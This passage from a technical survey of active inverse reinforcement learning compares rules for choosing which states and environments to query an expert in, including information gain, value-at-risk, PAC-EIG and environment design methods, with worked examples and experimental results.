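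Here $p(\tau \mid s, D)$ is the learner's predicted distribution over demonstrations, averaged over the rewards that are still possible. The formula is the entropy of this distribution minus the entropy that would remain if the reward were known. A starting state therefore scores well when the candidate rewards give confident but conflicting predictions.

In the five-cell corridor, suppose the expert is exactly optimal and the learner thinks $x$, the reward for arriving in cell 1, is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. From cell 4 or cell 3 the expert steps right for every $x$ in that range, so a demonstration from either cell has an EIG of 0 bits. From cell 2 the expert steps left if $x$ is above 0.81, which has a probability of 9.5%. The EIG is then

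$$-0.095 \log_2 0.095 - 0.905 \log_2 0.905 \approx 0.45 \text{ bits}.$$

So the learner asks for cell 2, which a teacher who knew $x$ would also choose. After the expert answers, every start has an EIG of 0. If the expert stepped right, $x$ could still be anything from −1 to 0.81, and the learner would have to change the dynamics to find out more, which Villin and colleagues allow.

A longer corridor gives the learner more starts to choose from. With 49 cells between the ends, 25 of the starts give no information about $x$, because the expert goes right from them for every $x$ up to 1. The start beside the left end gives almost a full bit, since the expert goes left from there if $x$ is above 0.006. If the expert goes left, the best next start is three cells to the left of the middle, where the expert goes left only if $x$ is above 0.53. Each further answer roughly halves the remaining range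 until no start can divide it.

Noise changes these numbers substantially. If the expert in the short corridor is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 2$, it may step left, step right or stay in cell 2, and observing its action there gives only about 0.08 bits of information. Unlike with a perfect expert, though, it is worth asking about the same cell more than once.

In larger tasks the learner has to estimate the EIG by simulation. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, draw candidate rewards from the posterior, simulate demonstrations for each, and average the difference of logarithms in the formula. They need about half as many simulated demonstrations when they concentrate them on the starts that look most promising. In the experiments for Bajgar and colleagues' paper on PAC apprenticeship learning, recomputing the posterior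 after each answer took between 5 seconds and 5 minutes, and scoring the queries added almost no time.

### Asking where the policy is uncertain

The first active method for IRL used a different score, called policy entropy. In *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) have the learner ask for the expert's action in the state where it is least sure of the expert's policy. Each reward sampled from the posterior implies a probability for each action in a state. For each action, the learner sorts these probabilities into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10% to 20%, and computes the entropy of their distribution across the bins. The state's policy entropy is the average of these entropies over the actions.

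If the expert is exactly optimal and never indifferent, policy entropy ranks single-action queries much as EIG does, but the rankings can differ when the expert makes mistakes. Bajgar and colleagues give an example with two states, two actions and $\beta = 2$. In the first state, one action is worth either 5 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 1. In the second state, each action is independently worth 3 with probability 90% and 2 with probability 10%, so either might be better. The first state has two equally likely policies, so its policy entropy is 1 bit. The second has three possible policies, with probabilities of 82%, 9% and 9%, so its policy entropy is 0.860 bits. A learner that chooses queries by policy entropy therefore asks about the first state, even though it already knows which action is better there.

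The expert's answer in the known state would also tell the learner almost nothing about the reward. The two policies take the first action there 99.97% and 99.999% of the time, so one observed action barely distinguishes them. The EIG formula gives an expected gain of about 0.0001 bits for a question in that state, against 0.085 bits in the uncertain state. Policy entropy measures the learner's uncertainty about the action probabilities, but the expert's answer reveals only a single action.

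The example is slightly unfair to the original method, because with ten bins both of those policies fall into the top bin and the known state scores 0. But the problem returns if the first action is worth either 1.5 or 2. The expert then takes it 73% or 88% of the time, respectively, so the probabilities fall into different bins and the known state scores 1 bit again.

### When the answers generalise

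Lopes and colleagues tested policy entropy in several simulations. In one, the expert walks along a line of 21 positions towards the highest point of an unknown curve. The learner started with labels for three positions at each end, then queried positions 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, much as the bisection method would. After these four answers, it had the right policy for a peak at 0.15.

In a 15-by-15 grid where only the goal's position was unknown, their learner needed about a third as many labels as one that asked about random states. It had no apparent advantage in a 10-by-10 grid where every cell had its own independent reward. When there is a single goal, the expert's step in one cell rules out goals all over the grid, but when rewards are independent, that step gives little information about what the expert would do elsewhere, so the learner has to ask nearly everywhere however it chooses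 its questions.

Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put this on a firmer footing. Their learner starts with a finite list of candidate rewards. For each state, it adds up the posterior probability of the candidates under which each action is optimal, and it asks about the state where the leading action has the least support. (One version of the algorithm sometimes asks instead about one of two similar states with different leading actions.) If the candidates are related to one another in a suitable way, the learner identifies the right one with probability at least $1-\delta$ after

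$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

queries, where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of candidates that imply different policies. The number $\lambda$ is smaller when the expert is noisier or when even the best questions divide the candidates badly.

The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, so long lists are practical. With two actions, an expert who errs 10% of the time, a learner that allows for 20%, and the most favourable relation between the candidates, $\lambda$ is about 0.09. For $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is then about 100 queries for 500 candidates and 180 for a million. The result fails for a list that contains every possible policy, where an answer in one state has no bearing on any other state. In that case, Melo and Lopes expect only a negligible gain from choosing the questions.

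In Melo and Lopes's experiments, the learner picked out the right reward from a list of 500 after about 10 labels in a driving task with 16,875 states, and after about 20 in a maze with 900. The size of the task mattered less than how much the candidate rewards' policies overlapped. In these large tasks, they compared their method only with another active one, which did about equally well, so we can't tell how many labels random questions would have taken. The learner's problem was also made easier by starting with a list of 500 rewards that was sure to include the true one.

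### Asking where a mistake would cost most

Entropy does not reflect how much reward a mistake would lose. In the short corridor, the learner would ask about cell 2 even though a mistake there could lose at most 0.19. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, score each state by how badly the learner's current policy might do from there. They compute the policy's regret under each reward sampled from the posterior and take a high percentile, such as the 95th, which is called the value-at-risk of the policy loss. In the corridor, a learner that plans with the average reward, $x = 0$, walks right from cell 2, and its value-at-risk there is 0.09.

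The learner stops asking questions once the highest value-at-risk in any state is below a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, the learner in the corridor would not ask anything. Brown and colleagues suggest expressing the tolerance as a percentage of the best attainable return, since a raw loss is hard to interpret.

A small grid with coloured cells illustrates how value-at-risk differs from policy entropy. From every cell on the right-hand side, the expert has to cross a blue cell. A learner using policy entropy keeps asking about cells beside the blue ones, whereas a learner using value-at-risk moves on to asking about a yellow cell that it could avoid. In 8-by-8 grids with 48 features, value-at-risk reduced the policy's loss faster than policy entropy did.

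The gain over random questions depended on the task. In a grid where barriers left few informative places to ask, random questions took 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. In another set of grids, where the human criticised the learner's own trajectories, the gain was small. Brown and colleagues attributed this to features and rewards so dense that almost any query was informative.

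The state with the highest value-at-risk is not always the best one to ask about. Bajgar and colleagues show this with two rooms in sequence. In the first, one button gives a reward of 2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second room, where one button gives 10 and the other −10. The learner does not know which button is which in either room. If it starts in the first room, it could lose 4 there and, with a discount of 0.9, another 18 in the second, so the first room has a value-at-risk of 22, against 20 for the second. The learner therefore asks about the first room, although most of the possible loss from there occurs in the second. If it is equally likely to start in either room, a clear answer about the first reduces its expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5, while a clear answer about the second reduces it to 1.

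### The jail state

In the methods of Lopes, Melo and Brown, the learner mainly asks the expert for single actions. In 2023, Sehee Kweon, Himchan Hwang and Frank Park proposed a score for whole demonstrations in *Trajectory-Based Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Learning from Demonstration*. The learner predicts the expert's actions by averaging over its posterior. For each possible starting state, it adds up the entropy of this prediction over the states in the trajectory it expects to see. It then requests a demonstration from the starting state with the highest total.

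This action entropy resembles the first half of the EIG but leaves out the second. It therefore treats all unpredictability in the expert's actions as uncertainty about the reward, including the randomness that would remain if the learner knew the reward exactly. Bajgar and colleagues built a 6-by-6 grid to expose the problem, with an inescapable "jail" in one corner. All five actions there have the same effect, so a Boltzmann-rational expert takes each of them 20% of the time. The entropy is $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits per step, which is the highest possible, so the learner requests a demonstration from the jail. The demonstration doesn't change the learner's posterior, so the scores stay the same and the learner keeps requesting the jail forever.

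The EIG of the jail is 0 because the same 2.32 bits appear in both halves of the formula and cancel. In the experiment, learners using EIG found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs, while learners using action entropy learned nothing useful.

A jail is an extreme case, but milder ones are common. In 8-by-8 grids with random rewards, choosing states by action entropy helped at first but stalled after about 50 queries, when it kept selecting states where several actions were about equally good. An ordinary terminal state causes the same problem if the learner is allowed to ask about it, since no action makes a difference there.

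### Learning the reward or learning what to do

Sometimes the goal is to learn the reward itself, for example to understand what a mouse in a maze is after. For this, Bajgar and colleagues recommend the EIG about the reward, which they call Reward-EIG. But if the learner only has to act well in this environment, it doesn't need much of that information. For example, once it has learned to walk around the lava, it doesn't need to determine whether the penalty for lava is 60 or 90.

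Choosing questions by how much information they give about the learner's regret can miss an obvious mistake. Suppose the learner knows that one action is worth 0 and that the other two are worth +50 and −100, but not which of those two is which. It takes the safe action, because a guess between the others is worth −25 on average. Its regret is 50 in either case, so a question about this state gives no information about the regret and scores 0, although the learner is certain that it is acting suboptimally.

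Bajgar and colleagues avoid this by comparing the learner's action with each alternative separately. For state $s$, alternative $a$ and learner's policy $\pi$, the immediate regret is

$$R(s,a) = \max\{0,\ Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\pi(s))\},$$

the value lost by taking the learner's action once instead of $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. They sort it into three classes: zero, positive but below $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$, and at least $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$. Their acquisition function, PAC-EIG, is the expected information gain about these classes over all states and actions. In the example, the learner is unsure which of the two risky actions would have been better than the safe one, so the question gets a positive score.

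PAC-EIG also handles the earlier examples better. When the best action in one state is known, every class there is known too, so PAC-EIG asks about the other state. In the example with two rooms, asking about a room gives information only about that room's button. If the tolerance is large enough to allow a loss of 4, PAC-EIG asks about the second room.

Reward-EIG is the safer choice if the environment may change later. It keeps querying the expert for as long as the expert's behaviour reveals more about the reward, even when the answers no longer improve how the learner acts in the current environment. PAC-EIG stops once the learner has learned how to act there.

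### A guarantee for PAC-EIG

The target is a PAC policy, which here means that its regret, given the data, is below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Bajgar and colleagues proved that PAC-EIG reaches this target after an expected number of single-action queries of at most

$$\frac{4\log(3)\,A^3(A-1)^4S^2}{\delta\left(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)^2}$$

for $S$ states and $A$ actions, whatever the prior over rewards. According to them, this is the first such guarantee for an active learner with a noisy expert.

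The proof starts from a learner that has not reached the target. Total regret is a discounted sum of immediate regrets, so if the total is at least $\varepsilon$, the immediate regret must be at least $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ in some state. Since there are $S$ states, at least one of them has a probability of $\delta/S$ or more of having an immediate regret that large.

The next step is to show that asking the expert about this state is informative. The learner takes the action that is most likely to be optimal, so that action is optimal with probability at least $1/A$. Either the learner's action is optimal, or some alternative is better by at least $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$, in which case the expert prefers the alternative by a factor of at least $e^{\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$. The expert behaves differently in these two cases, so its answer provides at least some minimum amount of information.

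Finally, the learner's initial uncertainty about the classes is finite, so it can fall by at least a fixed amount only a limited number of times. Dividing the initial uncertainty by that amount gives the bound.

For the 10-by-10 grid in their experiments, with five actions, $\beta = 4$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the bound is about nine trillion queries. The initial uncertainty is at most 2,200 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the theorem guarantees a gain of only $2.4 \times 10^{-10}$ nats per query. The guaranteed gain is this small partly because the theorem has to cover mistakes so slight that the expert prefers the better action by only 4%. The version of the theorem that Bajgar and colleagues published in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* has smaller constants and gives about 360 billion queries for the same inputs.

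In the experiment, a variant of PAC-EIG reached the target within about 50 queries, so the theorem doesn't help estimate how much of an expert's time is needed. It does show that PAC-EIG cannot get stuck the way action entropy does, because as long as the target is unmet, some question is worth asking and the learner will find it.

### Which methods did best in the gridworlds

The variant that eliminated regret after about 50 queries, or one for every two cells in the 10-by-10 grid, weights each immediate regret by how often the learner's policy visits the state. The weighting matters in this grid because the agent always starts in one of two cells and never visits much of the rest. Without it, PAC-EIG did only about as well as Reward-EIG and value-at-risk, so the gain came from the weighting rather than from the choice between regret and reward.

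The differences shrank in 8-by-8 grids where the agent could start anywhere. Reward-EIG and the regret-based scores performed about equally well on both objectives, and value-at-risk roughly matched them. All beat random choice, policy entropy and action entropy. When every state matters, finding out about the reward is nearly the same as finding out about the learner's mistakes. Bajgar and colleagues consider value-at-risk a strong option despite the two-room example.

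These results come from 16 random instances of each kind of grid. In all of them, a simulated expert followed the Boltzmann formula exactly, and the learner knew the expert's $\beta$ and the dynamics. The experiments therefore show how well the scores work when the learner's model is right, but not how well they work when the expert's real discount differs from the one the learner assumed, as in the previous section.

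### Whole demonstrations or single labels

An expert can answer a query with one action or continue to the end of the task. A whole demonstration is at least as informative as its first action, and Bajgar and colleagues found in their workshop paper that learners progressed faster per query with whole demonstrations. The demonstrations averaged 8.8 steps. Learners did better when they could instead ask for the same number of single actions in states of their choice, because they could use each answer to choose the next state, while most steps of a demonstration pass through states they would not have chosen.

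In the corridor, the expert's first step from cell 2 gives all the information the demonstration can provide, and the walk through cells 3 and 4 adds nothing. Similarly, in the structured grid with the jail, nearly all the information was in a few states, and a single label in one of them was almost as good as a demonstration.

The choice therefore depends on how much effort each kind of answer takes. A driver can produce hundreds of actions in a few minutes in a simulator, but would take much longer to label hundreds of unrelated snapshots. Cui and Niekum point out that people aren't used to picking the best action in a single state without context. In their *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (2018), the learner performs a trajectory and the human marks its good and bad parts. Brown and colleagues compared this method with their own version, which picks the trajectory by value-at-risk.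 Cui and Niekum's method, which computes information gain, learned more per query but took 866 seconds to choose each one, compared with 0.01 seconds for value-at-risk.

Out-of-context questions may also lower the quality of the answers. The acquisition functions above assume that the expert is equally reliable everywhere, but informative situations are often odd, and people may answer less reliably in them. Halving $\beta$ roughly quadruples the number of queries in the PAC-EIG bound, so an informative question can lose much of its advantage if it confuses the expert.

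### When the learner has to get there first

So far the learner has been able to put the expert in any state. A robot in an unfamiliar building can't do this. It begins each attempt at the same door and has to walk to the place it wants to ask about, without knowing where the corridors lead. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) presents an algorithm for this setting, AceIRL. The learner sees the expert's recommended action in each state it visits, and learns the dynamics by moving around.

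AceIRL keeps an error bar on the reward of every state and action, and each error bar shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. A simple greedy version treats the error bars as rewards and plans the route that collects the most uncertainty. The full version instead picks the route that should leave the least uncertainty after the next batch of attempts, and it ignores uncertainty about policies that are clearly bad.

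For tasks of $H$ steps with rewards up to $R_{\max}$, both versions need at most on the order of

$$\frac{H^5 R_{\max}^2 S A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, up to logarithms, where $\varepsilon$ is now an error in the Q-values. Lindner and colleagues derive the same bound for a learner that has a simulator and samples every state and action equally often. In the worst case, then, having to walk costs nothing extra in the order of growth, but clever exploration doesn't improve on uniform sampling either. The full version has another bound, which is lower when the alternatives to the best action are clearly worse than it.

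The table gives the average number of samples each method needed to bring the regret below 40% of the worst possible. The methods updated after every batch of 50 attempts in the first two tasks and after every attempt in the others.

| Task | Uniform sampling with a simulator | Random exploration | AceIRL, greedy | AceIRL, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 1,900 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
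| Double Chain | 1,980 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Chain | 78 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| Gridworld | 43 | 45 | 46 | 48 |

In the Four Paths task, the agent starts where four long paths meet, and only one of them leads to a reward. The greedy version did worse than random exploration because it used a whole batch of attempts on wherever the uncertainty was highest at the start. The full version saved 40% of the samples on Four Paths and half in the Double Chain, but none in the small gridworld. Larger batches reduced its advantage, and with 200 attempts per batch it was only slightly better than random exploration on Four Paths.

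The simulator column gives results for a learner that could jump to any state. On the two harder tasks, it needed about a sixth as many samples as the best explorer, even though it spread its questions evenly. Being able to set up a situation for the expert can save more samples than a good rule for choosing among the situations the learner can reach.

### People and continuous tasks

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated experts in small grids, and none of the exceptions tests the whole idea. For example, Lopes and colleagues ran their method on a continuous square with a goal and a puddle to avoid. The learner sensibly asked about situations near the edges of both, but the expert was still simulated.

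Brown and colleagues also ran more realistic tests. In one, they drove a simulated car with a keyboard, and as they supplied more demonstrations, the learner asked about rarer situations and corner cases. In another, a robot learned where to put a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table, where positions could vary continuously. It generated 50 random arrangements of the other objects and asked about the one with the highest value-at-risk, which led to smaller placement errors than asking about random arrangements. They used synthetic demonstrations for these measurements to avoid rearranging the table for hundreds of trials, then checked the learned rewards on a real robot.

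*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that a robot that chose the demonstrations needed significantly fewer state-action pairs before it stopped, with no loss of accuracy in judging whether it had seen enough. In a separate study in the paper, people gave demonstrations one at a time through an online interface, and the study compared three ways for a robot to decide that it had seen enough. *Give Me an Example Like This* (2024) lets a learner request whole demonstrations when it is unsure of its policy, but it uses them to speed up ordinary reinforcement learning and does not infer a reward.

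None of these studies measures how much time active selection saves the person answering the queries. A count of queries leaves out the time it takes to set up an unusual situation, to understand it, and to wait for the next one. On the tasks where active selection did best, it needed about a third as many queries as random selection, so it would save no time if each chosen query took a person three times as long to answer as a random one.

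## Choosing the environments in which the expert acts

The learner can gain more information by changing the environment than by choosing where the expert starts. Suppose again that the expert in the five-cell corridor is exactly optimal, and that the learner thinks $x$, the reward for arriving in cell 1, is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. In the original corridor, the best query is a demonstration from cell 2, which gives 0.45 bits of information. But if the learner first builds a wall between cells 4 and 5, an expert in cell 2 can collect only $x$ or nothing. It steps left exactly when $x$ is positive, which has probability one half, so the demonstration gives one bit.

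If the expert stays put, $x$ is negative, and the learner can narrow down its value by adding a gamble. Suppose a new action in cell 2 leads to cell 5 with probability $p$ and to cell 1 otherwise. Staying put still earns 0, so the expert gambles only if $p + (1-p)x$ is positive. This requires $x$ to be above −0.5 when $p = 1/3$, and other values of $p$ give other thresholds.

### Setting any task

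In the repeated IRL of Amin and colleagues, one person faces a series of tasks. Each task has a known reward, such as a bonus for parking a car. The person also has an unknown reward that stays the same across tasks, such as a dislike of boxing in other cars, and acts optimally for the sum of the two. A learner that can choose the tasks can vary the known reward to learn about the unknown one. In the walled corridor, it could set a known reward of 0.5 for entering cell 1, and the expert would enter if $x$ was above −0.5.

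Their construction runs this test in every state at once. The reward of one reference state is fixed at 0. In every other state $s$, the expert can either stay or move to the reference state, and the choice is permanent. If $\theta(s)$ is the expert's own reward and $R(s)$ is the learner's bonus, the expert stays when $\theta(s) + R(s)$ is positive. The learner sets each bonus to minus the midpoint of the remaining range for $\theta(s)$, so each task halves every range. If the ranges start at −1 to 1, the midpoints are within $2^{-n}$ of the true rewards after $n$ tasks. Seven tasks therefore give an accuracy of 0.01, regardless of the number of states.

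In each of the seven tasks, the learner has to see what the expert does in every state, which for the 49-cell grid means 48 choices per task and 336 in all. The search also cannot recover from a mistake, because it never returns to a half that it has discarded. If the expert errs in 1% of its choices, the chance that all 336 are right is about 3%.

In their earlier paper, Amin and Singh get nearly the same result without bonuses, by changing only where the actions lead. The learner finds the expert's favourite state through a knockout tournament, in which the expert chooses which state in each pair to stay in. One environment can hold all the pairs in a round, so six environments are enough for 49 states, and six more find the least favourite state. In each remaining state, the learner offers the expert a choice between staying there forever and a gamble between the best and worst states,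 and adjusts the odds by bisection. On a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, six more environments determine every reward to within 0.01, for a total of at most 18.

### Tasks the learner does not choose

Amin and colleagues also study the case where the learner does not choose the tasks, which may arrive in the worst possible order. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy loses more than $\varepsilon$. The aim is to make few such mistakes.

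Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards and acts on the one at its centre. A demonstration after a mistake shows that the true reward lies on one side of a plane through the centre. The learner discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains. With $d$ unknown rewards, each mistake multiplies the volume by at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$. The volume cannot shrink for ever, because a mistake never rules out rewards very close to the true one. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

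$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is about 26,000 mistakes with the grid's 48 unknown rewards and about 100 with three. If the person shows single trajectories instead of a full policy, the bound grows by a factor of about $1/\varepsilon^2$. In that version, the person starts from the state where the learner went wrong, because a fresh attempt might never reach it.

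No algorithm can keep the number of mistakes below the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ in the worst case. The proof uses tasks that each concern a single state, with a bonus that makes both answers equally likely, so the learner is wrong half the time and learns about only one state. Choosing the tasks removes the factor $d$ from the number of tasks, mostly because one task can include a question about every state. The seven chosen tasks still require about $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ individual choices by the expert.

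A learner can make few mistakes without learning the correct reward. If it keeps getting the same task, it copies the first demonstration and never errs again, but learns nothing about the rest of the reward. In an intermediate case, the learner can set the bonuses but not the dynamics. It can then identify the reward only if the available policies differ enough in the states they visit. If the expert's actions do not affect which states it visits, the learner learns nothing about the reward, whatever bonuses it sets.

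### Choosing from a limited set

An experimenter can move the walls of a maze but cannot make every square offer a gamble between the best and worst squares. For a limited set of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule. The learner keeps the set of all rewards that fit the behaviour so far. For each available environment, it calculates how much of the volume of this set the expert's least informative response would rule out, then picks the environment with the largest amount. In the corridor, a start in cell 2 is guaranteed to remove only 0.19 from a range of length 2, while the wall is guaranteed to remove 1.

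This greedy rule optimizes only the next step, but it cannot do much worse than the best possible plan. If the best plan for $n$ environments is sure to rule out a volume $V^*$, the greedy rule comes within $\varepsilon$ of $V^*$ after $n \ln(V^*/\varepsilon)$ environments. Coming within 1% of $V^*$ therefore takes at most about $4.6n$ environments. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an environment never rules out more volume after other experiments than it would have before them.

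Amin and Singh tested the greedy rule on the 10-by-10 mazes described earlier, where even the best single maze left an error of more than 5 in the worst cell. They could not compute the rule exactly, so in each round they drew ten random mazes and picked the best, using 1,000 sampled rewards to estimate the volumes. After 25 mazes, the error was 0.27. The better of two methods that drew mazes blindly had an error of 0.97 after 25 mazes, a level the greedy rule reached after 16. Most of the improvement over a single maze therefore came from using many mazes, but choosing them removed nearly three quarters of the remaining error. The blind methods seemed to have stopped improving.

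### Where the current estimate would do worst

Volume treats all uncertainty alike, including uncertainty that would never affect a decision. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by the return at stake. Their learner picks the environment $P$ that attains

$$\max_{P}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{r \mid D}\left[J_P^*(r) - J_P(\pi; r)\right].$$

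The bracketed term is the regret of policy $\pi$ if $r$ is the true reward, and the expectation averages it over the learner's posterior. Minimizing over policies gives the one with the lowest expected regret, which is the optimal policy for the average reward under the posterior. Maximizing over environments then selects the one where this lowest expected regret is largest.

In the original corridor, the best compromise from cell 2 is to walk right, with an expected regret of 0.009. With the wall in place, the lowest expected regret the learner can achieve is 0.25, so it asks for the demonstration there. With both ends walled off, every policy earns nothing and the regret is 0, so the learner has no reason to build that corridor. If the maximum regret across the available environments falls to 0, the average reward gives an optimal policy in all of them, and the learner can stop.

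For small tasks, Kleine Buening and colleagues combine this objective with Bayesian IRL in an algorithm called ED-BIRL. To combine demonstrations from several environments, the learner just multiplies their likelihoods. Larger tasks have no convenient posterior, so ED-AIRL instead fits a separate reward to the demonstrations from each environment and a joint reward to all of them. It fits these rewards with adversarial IRL (AIRL), a form of adversarial imitation that also recovers a reward. It then looks for the environment where a policy trained on the joint reward scores worst under the separate rewards. This measures disagreement between estimates, which is only a rough guide to what the learner doesn't know. ED-AIRL also assumes that the reward depends on the state alone, because the same action can mean different things in different environments.

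One example of ED-BIRL uses a maze with three goals and some lava. The expert walks to the nearest goal, so its demonstrations in a fixed maze reveal only one. The learner could add, move or remove obstacles, and it saw two demonstrations in each maze it built. After three mazes it had located all three goals and most of the lava, because each new maze blocked the way to the goals already found. Three mazes with randomly placed obstacles were not enough. In a second layout, even eight random mazes did not reveal all the goals, because the shortest route kept leading to the same one.

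Another possible score is the expected information gain of Bajgar and colleagues, which applies to environments as well as starting states, though their experiments varied only the starting state. *AMBER*, by Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues, generates environments with an information-theoretic algorithm that maximises the entropy of the expert's behaviour. If the expert is perfect and never indifferent, high entropy means that the behaviour is informative. If the expert is noisy, this kind of score needs a correction for the noise, or it can fail as action entropy did in the jail.

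### Variety or choice

A learner that chooses its environments also learns from several, and variety alone might explain its success. Kleine Buening and colleagues separated the effect of choice from that of variety on a continuous maze and four simulated robots. For each task they made 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 others for testing, by adding walls or changing gravity and the robot's body. Every method received 50 demonstrations. ED-AIRL and a version that picked environments at random spread them over five environments, or ten in the maze, while AIRL and behavioural cloning received all 50 in one. The table gives average scores in the test environments, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 100.

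| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment | Copying, one environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | 27 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |
| Ant | −86 | −95 | −97 | 69 |

(For copying on Hopper, the paper's main table has −6, which seems to have slipped in from another row. The figure here is from the fuller table in its appendix.)

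On Hopper and HalfCheetah, varying the environments raised the score by more than 20 points, and choosing them added nothing. In the continuous maze, random environments did no better than a single one, while chosen ones gained 18 points. That gain is uncertain because the random method's score had a standard error of 12 points over only five runs. The evidence is somewhat better in the maze environments available for demonstrations, where the chosen environments led to a score of 68 and the random ones 52, with standard errors of 4 and 7. The 16-point gain on Swimmer could also be due to chance.

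In the maze task, the agent had to collect three targets in any order, but the expert always took them from right to left. Trained on demonstrations from a single maze, AIRL learned a reward for that order, so when the right-hand target was blocked, the reward penalised collecting the others. More demonstrations in the same maze made no noticeable difference. ED-AIRL improved up to about 25 demonstrations, then levelled off at roughly 65% of the expert's performance.

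Part of the benefit of choosing environments depends on how many useless ones are in the set. In one of the 20 mazes the agent could not move, and others closely resembled the original. Random selection sometimes used its demonstrations on these mazes, while ED-AIRL avoided them in all five runs. The advantage over random selection would be smaller if the set were assembled more carefully.

On Swimmer, copying beat every method that inferred a reward and outscored the expert. The same swimming motion evidently worked in every body and under every gravity, so the learner did not need to replan. On Ant, copying again did well, while the policies trained on inferred rewards were worse than random. AIRL was already known to fail on this robot in its standard form, and better environments did not fix the problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues found its inference unstable in general. Choosing the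 environments can help only if the learner can turn the demonstrations into a usable reward.

### Curvature as a measure of information

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved no bound on how many demonstrations their method needs, but Villin and colleagues give one for a different selection rule. Their learner has a fixed list of environments and tries to minimise its worst regret over the list, which is the measure of transfer that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use. Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is entropy-regularised with a known $\beta$.

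The rule starts from the expert's best attainable value in environment $P$, regarded as a function of the weights $\theta$. The curvature of this function, a matrix $\mathcal{H}_P$, shows how strongly the expert's behaviour responds when the weights change in a given direction. If actions have certain outcomes and the expert always starts in the same place, the curvature is simply

$$\mathcal{H}_P = \beta \operatorname{Cov}(\phi(\tau)),$$

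where $\phi(\tau)$ lists the feature counts of an expert trajectory. A feature that the expert collects in varying amounts has a measurable weight. One that it always collects to the same extent has a curvature of zero, and no number of demonstrations in that environment will reveal its weight.

Suppose an expert with $\beta = 10$ decides once between entering cell 1 and getting nothing. If it enters with probability $q$, the curvature is $10\,q(1-q)$. For $x = -0.5$, the expert enters less than 1% of the time and the curvature is 0.07. An environment that made cell 1 more attractive by 0.5 would make both options equally likely and raise the curvature to 2.5. The expert's choice is most informative when the options are almost equally attractive, as in the binary search of Amin and colleagues.

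Curvatures add up over demonstrations. After $k$ demonstrations, the learner has accumulated $\mathcal{H}_k$, the sum of the curvatures of the environments it used. Its estimate of the weights is precise in directions where $\mathcal{H}_k$ is large and vague where it is small. For each environment on the list, it then computes

$$g_k(P) = \max_{v} \frac{v^{\top}\mathcal{H}_P\, v}{v^{\top}\mathcal{H}_k\, v},$$

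the largest ratio, over all directions $v$ that the list can reveal, between what one more demonstration in $P$ would add and what the learner already has. The learner asks for the next demonstration in the environment with the highest ratio.

Suppose the learner has accumulated 100 units of information about one feature and 1 about another. A demonstration in environment A would add 10 units about the first feature, and one in environment B would add 0.5 about the second. The ratios of new to accumulated information are 0.1 and 0.5, so the learner chooses B, although A offers more information in total. After eight demonstrations in B, the learner has 5 units about the second feature, and the two ratios are equal.

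Villin and colleagues also prove that the regret in $P$ is at most this ratio, $g_k(P)$, times a quantity that is the same for every environment. In an environment with a high ratio, behaviour depends heavily on weights that the learner hardly knows, so a policy trained on the current estimate may do badly there. The next environment to ask about is therefore always the one with the worst guarantee.

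### An error that does not depend on the length of the list

The true curvature depends on the true weights, so the learner has to calculate it from its current estimate. That estimate may be too poor at first to be of use. The theory therefore prescribes a warm-up, in which the learner takes the environments in turn until it has enough information in every direction that the list can reveal. After that it follows the ratios. If the warm-up takes no more than half of the $N$ demonstrations, the regret in every environment on the list is at most of the order of

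$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{N},$$

up to logarithms. Here $d_U$ is the number of independent directions that the list can reveal, and $d_\star$ is an effective dimension like the one in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound for a single environment.

The proof shows that the ratios cannot stay high. A demonstration with a ratio of $g$ multiplies the accumulated information in some direction by $1 + g$. The total in any direction grows at most in proportion to the number of demonstrations $N$, so its logarithm grows only about as fast as $\log N$. Across $d_U$ directions, the ratios can therefore sum to at most about $d_U \log N$, an average of $d_U \log N / N$ per demonstration.

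When the learner chooses environments, the number available affects only the warm-up. If it cycles through them instead, the corresponding bound has the number of environments in place of $d_U$, because most turns may go to environments that reveal nothing new. Choosing therefore has the better guarantee when there are more environments than unknown directions. If the environment is hard to rearrange, the learner can collect a batch of demonstrations each time, up to a large limit, without worsening the rate.

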